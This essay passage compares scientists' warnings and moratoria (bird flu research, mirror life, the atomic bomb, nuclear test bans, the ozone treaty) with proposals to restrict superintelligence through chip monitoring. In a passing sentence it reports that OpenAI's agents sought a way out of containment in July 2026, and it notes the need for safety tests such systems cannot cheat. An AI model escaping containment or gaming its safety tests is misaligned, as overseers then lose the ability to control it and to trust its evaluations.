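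The researchers extended the pause so that governments could review safety conditions. After almost eight months, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* argued that scientists should resume wherever their governments and institutions had approved the work. Scientists resumed after about a year in countries such as the Netherlands, Canada and China, before the United States had decided whether to allow it. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* quotes the researchers' argument that the benefits outweighed the risks because such a virus might emerge in nature anyway. So the people who wanted to do the research also judged when it was safe enough to restart, although they needed their governments' permission.

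Two years later, scientists disagreed publicly. In July 2014, a group that met at Harvard responded to American government laboratories' mishandling of smallpox, anthrax and bird flu. The group's statement said that accidents with regulated germs were happening more than twice a week on average in American laboratories (Cambridge Working Group, 2014). According to RT Magazine's *Scientists call for limit on creating dangerous pathogens*, the group wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks. Later that month a rival group, Scientists for Science, issued a statement saying that research on dangerous germs can be done safely and is essential for understanding disease.

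Both groups included respected virologists and microbiologists, so a minister could not have settled the matter by consulting experts. The American government stopped funding some of these experiments that October and lifted the restriction in December 2017, after setting up a review process for new proposals. It did not need scientific consensus for either decision, and it could act quickly because it was paying for the research.

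### Mirror life

Scientists warned about mirror life at an earlier stage of the technology's development than they had with recombinant DNA or genome editing. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each, including in its proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, it might get past many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and it could then harm them just by growing.

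In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards a mirror organism, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that the signers included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that someone might be able to build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), appeared with a long technical report on how people might make the bacteria and what harm they could do. Outside experts could therefore check the reasoning behind the warning, which they cannot do with a one-sentence statement.

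According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, the authors planned meetings for the following year, hosted by the National University of Singapore and others, where other experts would examine their findings and discuss precautions. UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. The recommendation advises governments but is not law. It also leaves open how much related research to allow, which matters because chemists want to make individual mirror-image molecules for medicines.

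It is too early to call the warning a success, because nobody has yet had the chance to defy it. James Smith, who co-wrote it, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people put the cost of making mirror life at roughly $500 million to $1 billion. That is far beyond the means of a lone scientist like He Jiankui, though a government could afford it. The warning would be seriously tested if the cost fell or somebody found a profitable use for the whole organism.

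The Collingridge dilemma was fairly mild for mirror life. Researchers could infer much of the danger from what they already knew about immune systems, without building a mirror bacterium. They have much less knowledge to draw on when assessing the dangers of superintelligence.

### What made waiting possible

Biologists found it easier to wait because they knew exactly what they had agreed not to do. A scientist in 1974 could tell whether she was joining a tumour virus to a plasmid, and a fertility doctor knows whether an edited embryo has been transferred to a womb. An AI company can't tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so the draft treaty limits computing power instead.

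The biologists also gave up little by waiting. Only seven months passed between the 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting, and nobody had an application to sell yet. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead of edited. AI companies would keep their existing products if a ban covered only superintelligence. But they compete over how quickly those products improve, so a company that stopped for seven months might fall behind its rivals.

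Many of the biologists who signed could stop the work themselves, and NIH could put pressure on most of the others. Signatories in AI are in a fairly similar position, since a handful of companies do the frontier work and some of their leaders have signed statements. But AI has no single funder that could put pressure on the rest. The best substitute is probably control over the supply of advanced chips, which the American government could restrict at home as it already does abroad. The biologists also had a reason to regulate themselves, because they feared that Congress would otherwise do it. The threat of legislation has been weaker in AI while the president opposes binding rules, though it may grow when the new Congress meets in January.

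The most important feature AI lacks is a way to make the work safe enough to resume. Anthropic has already adopted the principle of matching containment to risk, loosely modelling the levels in its 2023 safety policy on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. But biologists can count how many weakened bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and bacteria don't look for a way out, whereas OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. AI researchers would need both containment that holds such systems and a test that the systems can't cheat.

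A lone scientist would find it harder to defy an agreement to wait on AI than one on genome editing. He Jiankui needed only a small team, whereas training a frontier model takes far more money and computing power than one person could gather unnoticed. AI is closer to mirror life in that respect. But many more people will be able to defy an agreement if the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as fast as the treaty's drafters estimate.

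## Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer: from scientists' warnings to treaties

The biologists could stop their own experiments, but the physicists who feared nuclear weapons and the chemists who feared for the ozone layer had to persuade governments, as do most people who sign statements about AI. In 1963 three governments banned most kinds of nuclear test, and in 1987 two dozen agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. Both times, governments acted while experts still disagreed about how bad the harm would be.

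### Chicago, 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that other countries could have bombs within ten years and that an arms race would start as soon as the United States revealed its own. The scientists suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

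They meant their argument to hold whether or not the reader believed in arms control. If an international agreement was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach it, and if not, the United States should delay revealing the bomb to build a longer lead. They also warned that "no paper agreement can be sufficient", and proposed rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound of it. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require advanced chips to be monitored for much the same reason.

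On 1 June, ten days before the scientists finished their report, the committee advising the Secretary of War had already decided in favour of using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then considered the alternatives. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) reported that their colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous" and that the four could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Although they had just given advice on a military and political problem, they added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving such problems.

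In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asking Harry Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. This was a conditional prohibition, and its conditions were much easier to check than "broad scientific consensus". But neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's *Szilard Petition*. The signers couldn't publish it because the project was secret, so their names created no common knowledge outside the laboratory.

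Most of their colleagues seem to have shared some of their doubts. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave 150 of them five options:

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese observers, then offer another chance | 26% |
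| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 2% |

So 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was vague. It could mean an explosion over open water or an attack on a naval base, so an official could have cited the vote to support very different plans.

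Unanimity among the laboratory's scientists probably wouldn't have changed the decision. The government was at war, the bomb was nearly ready, and the scientists had no way to appeal to the public. But their forecast proved accurate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, several years earlier than Americans had expected, according to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966). By then the Franck Report was public, and it became a founding text of nuclear arms control, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016).

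### Signatures across the Cold War

Ten years after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a public warning about the hydrogen bomb and asked Albert Einstein to support it. Einstein agreed a week before he died. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) warned that a nuclear war might end the human race and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They thought a ban on nuclear weapons would be useful only as a first step, because both sides would start making bombs again once a war began.

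Petition organisers rarely reveal who turned them down, but Russell's list of hoped-for signers survives. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* reports that only five of the 15 people on it signed. Niels Bohr, Otto Hahn and the list's Soviet physicist did not. Russell found four others, which made eleven signers in all, including himself and Einstein.

Even some of the eleven signers objected to the text, which was more than a thousand words long. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, added a note limiting the call to renounce war to disputes between states, presumably to leave room for revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller would accept nuclear disarmament only as part of a balanced reduction of all weapons. Russell printed their reservations as footnotes and so kept two signers he might have lost if he had insisted on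 the text as written.

The manifesto's most lasting result was the Pugwash conferences. At the first, in July 1957, 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear dangers. The conferences gave scientists from the two blocs a regular way to talk when their governments were often deadlocked.

Two months before the first meeting, the American chemist Linus Pauling started a petition with a much narrower aim, an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. Within two weeks, 2,000 American scientists had signed it (Abrams, *Linus Pauling*, 2000). The petition had 9,235 names when Pauling submitted it to the United Nations in January 1958, according to Oregon State University, and the total eventually passed 11,000, from 49 countries.

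Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen, presented this as the opinion of the great majority of the world's scientists, though a list of signatures can't establish that. In a book published the same year, the physicist Edward Teller argued that fallout from tests did little harm and that the United States needed to keep testing. But the petition had a practical advantage over the manifesto. The biologist Kenneth Thimann told The Harvard Crimson that he had signed because someone had to begin somewhere, and because any breach of a test ban "could be readily observed".

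### What produced the test ban?

On 5 August 1963, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as the debris stayed within the testing country's borders. *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (Physics Today, 2009) notes that France and China did not sign.

Pauling won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. The committee's chairman, Gunnar Jahn, asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come about then without a scientist who had tirelessly warned of the dangers of testing. Abrams also finds the treaty "strikingly similar" to a draft that Pauling sent to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1961. But President Eisenhower had proposed banning only atmospheric tests in 1959, so the negotiators could have got the idea without Pauling's draft.

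There are at least two other explanations for the treaty, and one is fallout. In 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which alarmed people around the world before Russell or Pauling had issued their appeals. Researchers later found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth. Scientists' petitions helped people understand this evidence but were also partly a result of it. Russell and Einstein cited the fishermen in their manifesto.

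The other is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Its timing fits the treaty much better than the petition's does. Three years after Pauling went to the United Nations, the Soviet Union ended an informal halt to testing, and the nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. The treaty came nine months after the crisis. The crisis gave Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy a strong reason to agree on something, and years of argument about fallout had made atmospheric tests an obvious choice. I think Jahn claimed too much for Pauling, but without any public pressure, the two leaders might well have chosen something else.

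They left out underground tests mainly because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban, not because of fear of war or fallout. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from its radioactive debris, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake, and the Americans wanted inspectors to check. Jacobson and Stein describe how the talks stalled over who the inspectors would be. By 1960 both sides accepted that a third of the staff at each monitoring post would be Soviet and a third British or American, but they couldn't agree on how to choose the remaining third. They also disagreed about the seven-member commission in charge. The West wanted two members from the Soviet bloc and two from neutral countries, while the Soviet Union wanted three from its bloc and one from a neutral country.

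American diplomats meanwhile argued that nobody could make monitoring instruments tamperproof, while American scientists said it was possible. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The negotiators avoided the dispute by banning only tests they could monitor from a distance.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, and its three original signers have not tested in the atmosphere since. It did not stop the arms race that Franck and colleagues had predicted. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground.

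### A treaty before the proof

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics because they were cheap, stable and non-toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability also made them dangerous. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine sets off a chain reaction that destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from the most harmful ultraviolet light.

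Many American consumers acted on the warning before their government did. The diplomat Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators, recalled that their choices caused the domestic market for CFC sprays to collapse between 1976 and 1978. Consumers could easily switch to a pump or a roll-on deodorant, but replacing the CFCs in refrigerators and in the cleaning of microchips was much harder.

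European companies resisted controls for as long as they could. Benedick's team once found an official European Community negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The Vienna Convention of 1985, the first international agreement on the ozone layer, therefore committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts.

That same year British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that the scientists had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. Satellites had missed the hole because their computers rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. Chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere had more than tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone before the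 ozone collapsed. Scher and colleagues fear a similar pattern with AI.

By the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, the science was still surprisingly weak:

- Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live.
- Models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years at existing emissions, and their forecasts changed whenever scientists refined them.
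- The few available measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease.
- Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

Proof came six months later, in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible for both this decline and the Antarctic hole.

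Benedick nevertheless calls international scientific consensus "essential" to the treaty. Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate*, argues that ambitious policy doesn't need it. They disagree partly because they mean different things by consensus. Benedick means an accepted body of data and analysis, such as the nearly 1,100-page assessment that about 150 scientists from several countries produced in 1985. Those scientists agreed on what they had measured and what they still didn't know, but did not agree that CFCs were already damaging the ozone layer. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*.

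The ozone hole may have mattered more than Benedick's account suggests. NIWA (2025), New Zealand's institute for atmospheric research, lists it among the reasons countries accepted the treaty, because it was a dramatic sign that the problem was serious. Negotiators could officially set the hole aside while knowing that voters had heard of it. Not everyone thought governments had acted early. Gibson (2015) quotes a participant who recalled that Rowland found the response, which took 13 years, "very, very slow".

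### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs. In the 1970s it disputed Molina and Rowland's theory but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in March 1988, less than two weeks after the panel's report, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

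The 1988 report explains DuPont's last step but not its change in 1986, when the evidence was much weaker. By then DuPont had reason to expect American rules whatever other countries did. A legal petition had forced the Environmental Protection Agency to draw up a plan for protecting the ozone layer, according to *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021). American rules alone would have hurt DuPont without restricting its European rivals, whereas a treaty would bind them all. AI companies that want rules for everyone likewise want to avoid limits that don't apply to their rivals.

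DuPont had another reason to support a treaty, which would create a market for CFC substitutes. These cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. Some Europeans suspected that creating this market was the real purpose of the American position, much as David Sacks later accused Anthropic of seeking rules that suited it. DuPont probably did have a commercial motive, but the treaty still protected the ozone layer.

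CFCs also made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, and if they stopped building more capable systems, they would have no substitute to sell.

Other American producers helped resolve the scientific question. When the British government stopped funding its Antarctic ozone researchers in 1985, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid for their work. The association opposed controls, but Benedick says it wanted even more to settle the uncertainty so that companies could plan.

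### A treaty built to be tightened

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to freeze production of the main CFCs and then halve it by about the end of the century. This was far too little, because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere and chlorine would have kept building up even with emissions halved. Scientists soon calculated that the chlorine concentration had to fall from three parts per billion to two before the Antarctic ozone could recover, and that holding it steady would make the hole permanent.

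The negotiators had planned for mistakes of this kind. The protocol requires independent expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. If the evidence gets worse, members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without a new round of ratification. (Adding new chemicals does require ratification.)

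The first review, in 1989, found the original cuts inadequate. As Gallagher describes, representatives of about 60 countries met in London the following year and agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Members eventually expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

Countries had other reasons to join the treaty and stay in it. It gave developing countries extra time to comply and later a fund to pay for new technology. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join would lose customers or supplies. In the game between two companies, this corresponds to lowering the payoff from racing alone.

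The ozone treaty specifies who reviews the evidence and when, which the 2025 statement on superintelligence does not. Governments could use the same arrangement to loosen a restriction as well as tighten it. But the ozone panels could measure chlorine and compare it with a target, and nobody can yet measure AI safety that way.

### The climate contrast

Climate change shows that experts can agree strongly without producing quick action. Oreskes found such agreement in 2004, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein contrasts the American responses to the two treaties. The Senate approved Montreal unanimously, and Ronald Reagan praised it. But senators voted 95–0 against the approach taken at Kyoto, and George W. Bush rejected that treaty because it would harm the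 economy. Sunstein attributes much of the difference to Americans expecting the benefits of protecting the ozone layer to far exceed the costs, and expecting the opposite from Kyoto. Another difference is that a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, while almost every company and household burns fossil fuels.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Agreement among experts | Timing | Could others detect cheating? | Producers | Substitutes | Outcome |
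|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | Divided | Weeks before use | – | One government | Demonstration, blockade or invasion | Bomb used |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Fallout harmful, but dispute over how much | After 18 years of testing | Yes, from a distance | Four governments, three of which signed | Underground tests | Ban held among its original signers |
| Underground tests, 1963 | Dispute over detection | After 12 years of such tests | Not reliably without inspectors | The same four | Few | Left out of the treaty |
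| CFCs, 1987 | Shared data, but no proof of damage | 13 years after the warning | Mostly, from production and trade | Few large companies | Under development | Production almost ended |
| Greenhouse gases, 1997 | High | After warming had begun | Mostly, for fossil fuels | Nearly everyone | Expensive at the time | Emissions kept rising |
| Superintelligence, late 2026 | Serious risk, but dispute over its size | Before it exists | Partly, by monitoring chips | Handful of companies | Less capable AI | No binding agreement |

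In these cases, consensus about the harm was neither necessary for a treaty nor enough to produce quick action. Verification and substitutes look more important, but the table's six rows can't prove it, because five features with two possible values each can combine in 32 ways. The two successful bans also had several advantages, including few producers and an acceptable alternative, and the table can't show which mattered most.

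The comparison between the two kinds of nuclear test is the most informative, because the countries, the weapons and the year were the same. But the two kinds differed in more than verification, since underground tests also allowed the armed forces to keep developing weapons, as they wanted to.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember the ozone treaty because the warning was right and the treaty worked, and they have mostly forgotten warnings that came to nothing. In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann thinks even ozone and climate are only superficially alike, though many people treat one as a model for the other. Superintelligence differs from both at least as much as they differ from each other.

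All these treaties also concern when to impose a limit, whereas the 2025 signers want consensus before lifting one. The treaties offer no evidence on that, because nobody has asked scientists to agree that it is safe to start making CFCs again.
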